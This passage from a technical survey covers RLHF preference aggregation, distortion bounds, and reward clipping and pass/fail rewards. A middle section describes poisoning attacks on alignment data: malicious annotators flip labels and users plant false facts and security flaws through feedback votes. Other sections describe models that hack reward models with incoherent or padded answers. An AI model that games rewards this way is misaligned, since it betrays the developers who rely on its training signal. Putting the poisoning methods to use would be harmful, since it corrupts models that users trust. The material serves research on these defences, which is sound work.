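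The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the mean weight as the panel grows. The proof assumes that extreme weights are rare, but this doesn't guarantee that the median approaches the mean. If opinion is lopsided, the two still differ however many people take part, as they did for the medical advice that helped most users a little and seriously harmed a few.

### When annotators compete for influence

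A median can encourage lying if annotators have a different goal from Moulin's voters, who care where the median ends up. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider labellers who repeatedly report how likely one response is to be better than another. These labellers want as much weight as possible in the combined answer over time, whatever that answer is.

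Under a median rule, a labeller has influence only when the system picks their report, so each one tries to guess the median. In equilibrium they all report the same number, which could be any number, regardless of what they believe.

Hao and Duan propose adjusting each labeller's weight according to accuracy. Once the true answer is known, the system updates

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

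where α controls how strongly errors count. The squared error is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so honesty is the best strategy. With α = 0.5, a labeller who believes that a response is 70% likely to be better keeps 89.5% of their weight on average by reporting 0.7, and 85% by reporting 1.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) prove that the average loss relative to the best single labeller falls towards zero over time under their method, but not under a mean or a median. They explain that a median falls short even if everyone is honest, because it never gives full weight to the most accurate labeller.

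This method needs a true answer to check reports against. In the 2026 paper, drivers report whether a road is congested, and road sensors later measure whether it was. Judgments about whether a joke was funny or an answer was too blunt can't be checked this way.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Rules that ignore exaggeration also ignore real differences in how much people care. Suppose a model can give response A or B, and utility (how much a response is worth to someone) runs from 0 to 1. For 70% of users, B is worth 0.1 and A is worth nothing. For the other 30%, A is worth 1 and B is worth nothing. A's average utility is 0.30, more than four times B's 0.07.

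Suppose each person says which response they prefer, choosing according to the Bradley–Terry model with a score gap of β times the difference in utility. Here and in the rest of the discussion of distortion, β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more, not the weight of the KL penalty. At β = 10, the mild majority picks B 73% of the time and the strong minority almost always picks A. Overall, B wins 51.2% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher score. The majority vote of a large panel would make B's victory look nearly certain.

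*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example of the same form and notes that the harm has no limit if the minority's stake can keep growing. In this case, B would still win at least 51% of the comparisons even if A were worth a thousand times as much to the minority.

Averaging people's ratings would reveal that A is better if everyone is honest. But the majority could claim that B is worth 1 to them, and B would then average 0.70 and win again. A mean can take account of how strongly people feel, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

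### How much can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. For a given population, they divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility that a training method achieves. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 5 means users get only a fifth of it in the worst case. In the example above, always choosing B gives a ratio of 4.3.

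They prove that if each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible responses. This is close to β/2 unless β is small.

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

More reliable choices make the problem worse because they reveal less about how much people care. At β = 1, people choose a response that is better by 0.5 about 62% of the time, and one that is better by 1 about 73% of the time. At β = 10, both figures are above 99%.

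The proof balances a small group that cares a lot about one response against a large group that slightly prefers any of the others. With the right group sizes, every response wins exactly half its comparisons, so even unlimited data can't reveal which one the small group values so much. If each user answers several questions, a method could in principle use the pattern in that person's answers. But the standard methods don't use that pattern, so the same limit applies to them.

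Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit, with a distortion of about β/2. It searches for a mixture of responses that no other allowed mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each response a score. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Their distortion is at least about β when the model can move freely away from its reference model, and it can grow exponentially with β when a KL limit keeps the model close.

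The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. Nearly all comparisons involve a response C that the reference model almost never produces. The KL limit keeps the trained model from producing C often, so it is effectively choosing between A and B. Bradley–Terry training fits the many comparisons with C more closely than the few between A and B, so it can rank A and B in the wrong order.

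*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. In its analysis of RLHF with clipped rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to β × B. Here B is a limit on the logarithm of the factor by which a response's frequency differs between the comparison data and the reference model's output. If no response's frequency differs by more than a factor of 20, B is about 3. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible growth rate. Collecting comparisons on responses the model produces therefore avoids the worst results, but the comparisons still omit how strongly annotators prefer one response to another.

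These results all concern average utility, which can be high while some groups do badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to groups and notes that training separately for every combination of K overlapping groups could mean up to 2^K learning problems, each with only a fraction of the data.

### Keeping only the sign

Aouad and colleagues found a case where a coarser training objective recovers average preferences better. Ordinary reward modelling fits scores to match the share of people who choose each response. If people's preferences differ, one set of scores may not match every share, and the fitted scores can put some pairs in the wrong order. Ordinary reward modelling also gives less weight to people with firm preferences. For features with a Gaussian distribution, a person's weight is the average of p(1 − p), where p is their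 chance of choosing the first response in a pair. That product is 0.25 when the person is undecided on a pair and about 0.01 when they are 99% likely to choose one response.

The sign estimator replaces the logarithmic loss with a count of wrong predictions. It estimates which response usually wins, but not how often. If individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that wins more than half the time also has the higher average utility, so knowing the usual winner is enough to get the order right.

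In a simulation with AI personas based on real people, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, although these personas did not have to satisfy the symmetry assumption. The guarantee comes with slower learning. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an error that shrinks as 1/√n. The method also can't help the strong minority in the earlier example, because opinion there is lopsided and B still wins more than half the comparisons.

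### Poisoned votes

Some people want to corrupt a model rather than make it serve their own preferences better. According to *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025), the most realistic attacker is a malicious annotator who can change labels but not the prompts or responses. It adds that existing defences were of limited use in earlier experiments.

Ordinary users may also be able to poison a model if developers train on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on a seven-billion-parameter language model. The simulated attacker could write prompts and vote on the model's answers but could not write the answers. In the main experiments, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset.

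After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 51–65% of multiple-choice tests, up from 5%. It chose false financial news 81% of the time, up from 34%. In 60% of its answers to coding requests, it included a security flaw that the attacker had promoted. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

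The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. The main experiments used a method that trains on individual votes. When the model was trained with DPO instead, the poisoned answer appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues note that they could not test the safeguards commercial systems may have.

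### Why small labels still add up

A binary label limits how much damage one false vote can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate this limit for a simple form of DPO. Flipping a label changes the training gradient by at most 2β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The change doesn't depend on the current state of the model, so flips that push in the same direction add up. If the honest data produce a gradient of size G against the attacker's target, the attacker needs at least G / (2β) flips. This bound can prove that a small attack will fail, but it doesn't cap the damage from a larger one.

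Honest votes on other subjects may add little to this resistance. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback failed to dilute their attack because the poisoned votes all pushed the same way, while most of the ordinary votes had nothing to do with the target. Honest votes can matter more when an attacker wants to change the model more broadly. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that the number of new comparisons an attacker must add to steer the model towards a target policy is proportional to the size of the original dataset.

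An attacker needs a majority only on the subject they target, as with the flipped labels on a rare kind of request, because the breakdown point applies to each question separately. If that subject has 20 honest votes and the attacker adds 100 false ones, the attacker will control the majority vote or the median.

Limiting the influence of each label doesn't help either. If each label's influence is capped at 0.2, the attacker's maximum total influence falls from 100 to 20, but the honest voters' falls from 20 to 4, so the attacker still has five times as much. Such limits work against a few extreme values, but none of the attacker's votes is extreme.

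Limiting the influence of each person can work better. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs takes its median over people, so someone who submits 100 false labels counts once. If all 100 votes came from one account and the 20 honest votes from 20 others, the attacker would be one of 21 people in the median. But if the attacker spread the votes over 100 accounts, they would again control the median. Conitzer and colleagues describe a stronger requirement called false-name-proofness, meaning nobody can gain by using several identities. This matters for any vote held over the internet, including thumbs-up clicks.

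## Does clipping or squashing the reward prevent reward hacking?

Clipping or squashing the reward weakens the incentive to exploit a reward model's errors but doesn't correct them. A reward model can give one strange response an enormous score, and reinforcement learning will then push the language model towards that response. Developers can limit this by clipping the reward at fixed values, or by squashing it with a smooth curve that flattens out at high scores. Either method removes most of the extra reward for extreme scores, and in some experiments this has kept a model from collapsing completely. But if a bad response already outscores a good one, neither method can make it score lower than the good one.

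### Clipping in Atari games

Reward clipping became standard in research on Atari video games because it made training easier across games with different score scales, not because it prevented reward hacking. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes training the same kind of neural network on seven games, with changes in the game score as the reward. Some games had much larger scores than others, so every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This kept the updates to a similar size, and one learning rate worked for all seven games. The paper acknowledges that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

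Later work clipped rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect when all scores are whole numbers. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but both become 1, so the agent learns to score often rather than highly. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), clipping simplifies learning and works well when the number of rewards is a good proxy for their total, but otherwise it can produce poor strategies.

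Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called Pop-Art in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016). Pop-Art keeps the raw rewards but continually rescales the network's training targets to have an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Each time the scale changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the network's predictions, measured in points, stay the same. Across 95% of 57 games, typical gradient sizes varied by a factor of more than a million with raw rewards, almost 10,000 with clipping and less than 100 with Pop-Art.

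With Pop-Art, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher at Ms. Pac-Man. It did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, but much worse on some of the others. In Time Pilot, it rushed to destroy a mothership for a large reward, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to short-sightedness, because both agents considered only the next dozen or so seconds. Clipping happened to correct for this. Many later Atari agents, including Agent57, squashed their predictions of future reward instead of clipping the rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

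In Atari, the score is the goal, so a large reward is always worth having. But a learned reward model's highest scores may be mistakes.

### How far a bounded reward can move a model

The KL formula shows how much protection a bounded reward gives. Written with its normalising constant Z, it is

new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(reward / β) over the reference model's responses. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. Then exp(reward / β) is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1, because it averages numbers that are all 1 or more. Dividing one by the other gives

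new probability / reference probability ≤ exp(R/β)

The next table applies this to a reward between 0 and 1. The last column is for a response that the reference model produces once in a million attempts, assuming that only this response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0.

| β | Largest possible increase | New probability of the one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 in a million |
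| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | about 490 million times | 99.8% |

A ceiling of 1 is therefore a strong limit at β = 1 but almost no limit at β = 0.1. The ratio R/β also caps the KL divergence from the reference model. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form and uses it to justify limiting the reward.

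The bound applies to good responses too, so a tight limit on the reward can preserve the reference model's faults as well as its strengths. In an example from the same paper, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, training on those values raises the neutral answer's probability only to 23%. Widening the gap between the two values from 1 to 3 raises it to 69%.

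### Why a KL penalty can fail without a ceiling

If rewards have no upper limit, the KL penalty may not restrain the model at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

The proof constructs a model that occasionally produces a response with a huge error. Take all the responses that the reward model overrates by more than t points, and raise their total probability to 10/t. They now add at least 10 points to the average reward, however large t is. The KL cost is roughly

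(10/t) × log(new probability / old probability)

As t grows, the first factor shrinks, but the logarithm grows because larger errors were rarer to begin with, so the outcome depends on which changes faster. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, with an exponential tail, where that chance is exp(−t).

| Error threshold t | How often the model exploits the error | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, exponential tail |
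|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model raises its average reward by 10 points while behaving as before in 99.999% of its answers, so their quality hardly changes. The same would be true for a gain of 10,000 points, because a large enough t keeps the required change in behavior small.

A ceiling on the reward prevents the model from raising its average much through rare, extreme responses. If no reward can exceed 1, a response that the model uses 0.001% of the time adds at most 0.00001 to the average. To gain more, the model must exploit the error often, which increases the KL penalty. The ceiling must apply to each response's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing only the average reward would not help, because rare extreme responses could still raise that average with almost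 no KL penalty.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on the random sequences and Starling's on the Llama responses looked roughly Gaussian, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on the random sequences were ambiguous.

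Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would score unusually high. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to generate it. A model that used it in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise its average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail further out.

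A light tail doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors allow true quality to improve without limit if the errors are independent of that quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Suppose a reward model scores excellent and terrible answers correctly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers, even though the errors are Gaussian and average to zero. This kind of dependence might explain why reward hacking happens even with reward models that appear to have light tails.

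Bounding the reward also doesn't determine which responses get the top score. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) notes that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the equivalent of a heavy tail is a high concentration of responses near 1. If many of those responses are overrated, a ceiling doesn't separate them from the good ones. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives an error bound for rewards between 0 and 1, and this bound still grows as the language model moves away from the data used to train the reward model.

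A developer could change the penalty instead of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. For a broad class of reward tails, this keeps the average reward bounded at a fixed divergence.

### Turning the score into a preference

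Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting the reward. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the new one, then applies the logistic function σ:

PAR reward = σ(score − reference score)

The reference response comes from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward is the probability that the reward model assigns to the new response being better than the reference. This reward starts near 0.5, where it rises fastest with the gap between the two scores, and levels off as it approaches 1. Raising the gap from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 7 adds only 0.006. By default, PAR averages the reward over ten reference responses, though one worked about as well.

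The main comparison used Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, trained a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, and then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, here with a correction for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

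| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the running mean | 0.03% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Score clipped to within one running standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
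| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the responses became incoherent. When asked for presentation slides about microchips in aerospace, for example, the model produced a meaningless string of technical and poetic phrases.

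Changing the reward model instead of the reward gave mixed results. Averaging the weights of five reward models reached a win rate of 60.7%, but separating length from quality, or penalising large scores while training the reward model, ended at 0%. In a second epoch with the three best methods, PAR's win rate stayed high, while weight averaging and min–max scaling got worse.

A flattening curve might help because the reward model's probabilities were a poor guide to quality above about 0.8, though they tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments fairly well below that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of only 1.39, so over most of the range that raw scores can reach, a higher score doesn't reliably mean a better answer.

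PAR improves the best model a developer could get by less than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues report that it had little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). Its main benefit was to keep the model good for longer, so exactly when training stopped mattered less. A developer using raw scores could still have got a decent model by stopping early enough, but would have needed some measure other than the reward to know when to stop.

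### Why did clipping fail?

The clipped reward had a win rate of zero even though it was limited at every moment. One likely reason is that its limits moved during training. If the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 1, and a response that scores 5 gains nothing from the extra 4 points. As the model learns to write higher-scoring responses, the mean rises. If the mean reaches 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the ceiling is 5, and the same response earns its full score. The total increase over many updates therefore has no limit, even though the reward in each update does.

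This explanation is an inference, because Fu and colleagues did not test the same clipping rule with fixed limits. But they tried fixed upper limits on the raw score and found that lower limits reduced reward hacking, much as a stronger KL penalty did. Min–max scaling also uses moving limits, but it rescales the result to between 0 and 1, so a new extreme score shrinks the differences between all the others instead of making a higher reward available.

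Keeping the reward within a fixed range doesn't prevent reward hacking on its own, either. The researchers also tried a steeper logistic curve, shifted to the right so that it stayed nearly flat at first and then rose abruptly. Its values lay between 0 and 1, as PAR's do, but the model learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. With this curve, improvement increased the reward most at higher scores, where the reward model was less reliable.

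The exp(R/β) bound is too loose to explain PAR's success. The experiments used a KL coefficient β of 0.005, so a reward between 0 and 1 could raise a response's probability by a factor of exp(200), or about 7 × 10⁸⁶. PAR must therefore have helped mainly by changing how training proceeded, rather than by ruling out a bad final result.

### Less benefit without a critic

Fu and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from the critic, a second network that PPO trains alongside the language model to predict the total reward a partly written response will earn. PPO then makes a response more likely if it does better than predicted. Large, variable rewards are hard for the critic to learn, and its errors can cause large updates in the wrong direction. A final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so it is easier to learn.

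To test this, they trained four models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues with different algorithms. With PPO and raw scores, the win rate of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma2 model fell to zero, while PAR kept it stable. With A2C, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic, Gemma2-2B ended at about 40% with raw scores and 74% with PAR. GRPO has no critic because it compares each response with others in its group, and there the differences were smaller. Llama-3.1-8B ended at about 52% with raw scores and 62% with PAR, while Qwen3-4B did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. (A separate human check of 200 PPO comparisons gave win rates close to the AI judge's, though the two annotators were authors of the paper.)

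But the critic can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B showed clear reward hacking under GRPO, which has no critic, and none under A2C, which has one. PAR reduced the hacking under GRPO but didn't stop it, and plain DPO did better than both, at about 74%. So a bounded reward may be better at preventing sudden collapses caused by a failing critic than at keeping a model from gradually learning what the reward model overrates.

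The way GRPO computes advantages may also contribute to the smaller effect. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which can restore differences that squashing shrank. Squashing therefore offers little protection when every response in a group is on the flat part of the curve. Suppose five responses beat the reference by 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7 points. PAR reduces the lead of the best over the worst from 2 points to 0.006, but after GRPO's division the best response still has an advantage of about 1.07, compared with 1.41 with raw scores.

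### The argument from diminishing returns

The log-sigmoid transformation in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, who derive it from a definition of what alignment should achieve. They call a response "good" if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The aim is for the language model to write as the starting model would if only its good responses counted. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each response's original probability by its probability of being good. The KL formula multiplies by exp(reward) at β = 1, so the right reward is the logarithm of that probability:

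log-sigmoid reward = log σ(score − reference score)

Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, they would hardly notice the difference between the two responses. At β = 1, training on raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by only 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion for the raw scores and 1.09 for the log-sigmoid reward.

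The log-sigmoid reward has an upper bound of 0 but no lower bound. Well below the reference score, it falls almost one point for every point the raw score drops, while PAR is nearly flat both well above and well below the reference score.

| Score relative to the reference | PAR | Log-sigmoid reward |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | −10.00 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −5.01 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.007 |
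| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that a ceiling on the reward is enough on its own for the KL formula to have a solution. The choice of reference score can also limit how far the model moves. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues usually set it at the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, so 15% of those responses have at least a 50% chance of being good. This keeps Z from becoming tiny, so no response can become more than 2^(1/β) / 0.15 times as likely as before, which is about 13 times at β = 1 and 6,800 times at β = 0.1.

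In their experiments with a small version of PaLM 2, the log-sigmoid reward beat raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two AI judges. It also reduced two habits to which the reward models gave higher scores, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without squashing made no difference, and squashing without subtracting the reference score made results worse.

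The transformation also helps when a developer wants several qualities at once, because a very high score for one quality can no longer make up for a poor score on another. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, but the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities.

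These results look better than the 47.6% that Fu and colleagues measured, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried many KL penalty strengths and compared models at similar distances from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues used a single weak penalty.

### What saturation costs

Where the curve is flat, good and excellent responses earn almost the same reward. PAR's reference is the starting model, so a response can beat it 99% of the time and still leave a lot of room for improvement. If the reward model can reliably tell such responses apart, PAR discards useful information. Raising the reference score would move the steep part of the curve to better responses, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues warn that the transformation does nothing if the reference is too high.

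Wang, Lin and colleagues measured this drawback by steering finished models towards high-reward answers during generation, without further training. With one steering method, the average reward was 2.95 for the unsteered model, 3.10 with raw scores and 2.96 with capped scores, so the cap removed nearly all of the improvement. With another method, capping raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. The researchers attribute the losses to the cap treating excellent responses the same as acceptable ones. A smooth curve centred on a threshold chosen for each prompt did better with both methods, at 3.37 and 3.40. The reward model used for steering also produced these averages, so they can't show whether reward hacking occurred. However, GPT-4 rated the smooth curve's answers at least as good as those from raw scores about two thirds of the time.

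Saturation can also make serious failures score about the same as moderate ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Profits and losses really are heavy-tailed, but if the rewards are clipped, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one. PAR has the same weakness for low scores. A response 10 points below the reference earns only 0.007 less than one 5 points below, while the log-sigmoid reward keeps the full 5-point difference. A developer who trusts a reward model's very low scores more than its very high ones therefore has a reason to limit the reward only from above.

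## When does a pass/fail reward resist exploitation better than a graded score?

A pass/fail reward resists exploitation better than a graded score when the grader can tell good responses from bad ones, but the differences in its scores among the good ones reflect style more than quality. Every passing response earns the same reward, so training doesn't favour the longest or most confident one. A clipped or squashed score still ranks the responses below its ceiling. But a bad response that passes earns as much as a good one, so a pass/fail reward helps only if the threshold is in the right place.

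### What training does with two rewards

The KL formula follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out. At the best trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. This means that

reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability)

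is the same for every response. Solving for the new probability gives the formula, with its factor of exp(reward / β).

If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, training multiplies the probability of every passing response by one number and that of every failing response by another. With p as the reference model's pass rate,

new pass rate = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the reference model passes 40% of the time and β is 0.5. Then exp(1/β) is 7.39, and the pass rate after training is 2.96 / (2.96 + 0.6), or 83%. Each passing response becomes about 2.1 times as likely as before, and each failing one about 0.28 times as likely. If one passing response was three times as likely as another before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

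A graded score also changes the balance among the good responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, and the KL formula amplifies the bias along with the quality. Suppose a model gives a plain correct answer 20% of the time, an equally good but padded one 20%, and a wrong one 60%. A graded judge scores them 0.7, 1 and 0, while a pass/fail judge passes both correct answers.

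| Answer | Before training | Pass/fail, β = 0.5 | Graded, β = 0.5 | Pass/fail, β = 0.1 | Graded, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | 20% | 42% | 28% | 50% | 5% |
| Padded, correct | 20% | 42% | 51% | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong | 60% | 17% | 21% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Both rewards remove the wrong answers at β = 0.1, but the graded one also leads to padding in nearly every answer. If the padded answer really were better, the pass/fail reward would not reward the improvement.

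Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β, the weight on the KL penalty, approaches zero, the best solution approaches the reference model with its failing responses removed. This assumes a model that can adjust each response's probability separately. A real network may be unable to suppress the failures without also changing the mix of passing responses, and a pass/fail reward doesn't penalize that change. In an example with five possible responses, Dymetman compares a model that passes 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original mix with one that passes 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The second model scores higher once β falls below about 0.06. Dymetman argues that this is why models trained on pass/fail rewards often lose variety. With no KL penalty, a model that always repeats one passing answer scores as well as one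 that keeps them all.

### Training against false statements

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a pass/fail reward to reduce hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They continued training two finished reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real user prompts that call for factual answers. For each prompt, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. During training, a search tool picked the eight passages most relevant to each response, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked the response for contradictions with them. The response earned 1 if Qwen3-32B found none and 0 otherwise. Omissions and claims that the passages didn't cover didn't count as errors.

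The main graded alternative was VeriScore, which splits a response into separate claims and rewards the share that retrieved passages support. Another run used an AI judge's 0-to-10 rating of overall quality as the reward. Chen and colleagues also tried two methods without reinforcement learning: fine-tuning on the most factual of eight responses, and DPO on pairs of responses that differed in accuracy but not much in length.

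In the table, long-form hallucination is the share of incorrect claims in longer answers, and short-form hallucination is the share of short questions the model answers incorrectly. AlpacaEval again measures response quality, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability.

| Model and training | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
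| Qwen3-8B, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| AI judge's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Pass/fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.8% | 69.2% | 41.2 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 58.7% | 68.5% | 39.6 | 58.1 |
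| AI judge's rating | 68.1% | 67.2% | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Pass/fail | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

On the larger model, VeriScore came within about three points of the pass/fail reward on long-form hallucination, but response quality fell sharply. On the smaller model, the two rewards differed less in quality and more in hallucination. In biographies, the pass/fail reward cut the 8B model's average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the improvement did not come simply from emptier answers. The short-form result partly reflects the choice to count "I don't know" as a pass.

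A model trained with VeriScore can raise its reward without correcting anything. A response with 19 supported claims and one false one scores 0.95. Adding 20 trivial but true statements raises the score to 0.975, while the pass/fail reward stays at 0 until the false claim is gone. Chen and colleagues found that the VeriScore-trained model learned to write more general, superficial text.

### What the comparison isolates

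The gap between VeriScore and the pass/fail reward could have several causes besides the number of reward levels. VeriScore checks claims separately and requires support for each, while the pass/fail verifier checks the whole response only for contradictions. The two methods also retrieve passages differently. Chen and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to general ability, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. Longer training with VeriScore might have reduced hallucinations further, but it probably would have lowered quality even more.

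Variations on the reward help separate these causes. When the researchers made VeriScore pass/fail by cutting it at 0.5, training still reduced response quality, so having only two reward levels was not enough. But this cut is lenient, because a response can pass with nearly half its claims unsupported. The researchers also rewarded the share of claims that nothing contradicted. The model then wrote accurate but less relevant statements, so looking for contradictions instead of support was not enough either.

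The closest test of coarsening alone used the same verifier but had it rate each response from 0 to 10 instead of passing or failing it. The model exploited the verifier's bias towards certain styles of response, as the KL formula would predict. However, the instructions also differed slightly, since the rating expressed the verifier's confidence that the response contained an error. Together, the variations suggest that the benefit came from combining a strict check of the whole response with a reward that ignored everything else.

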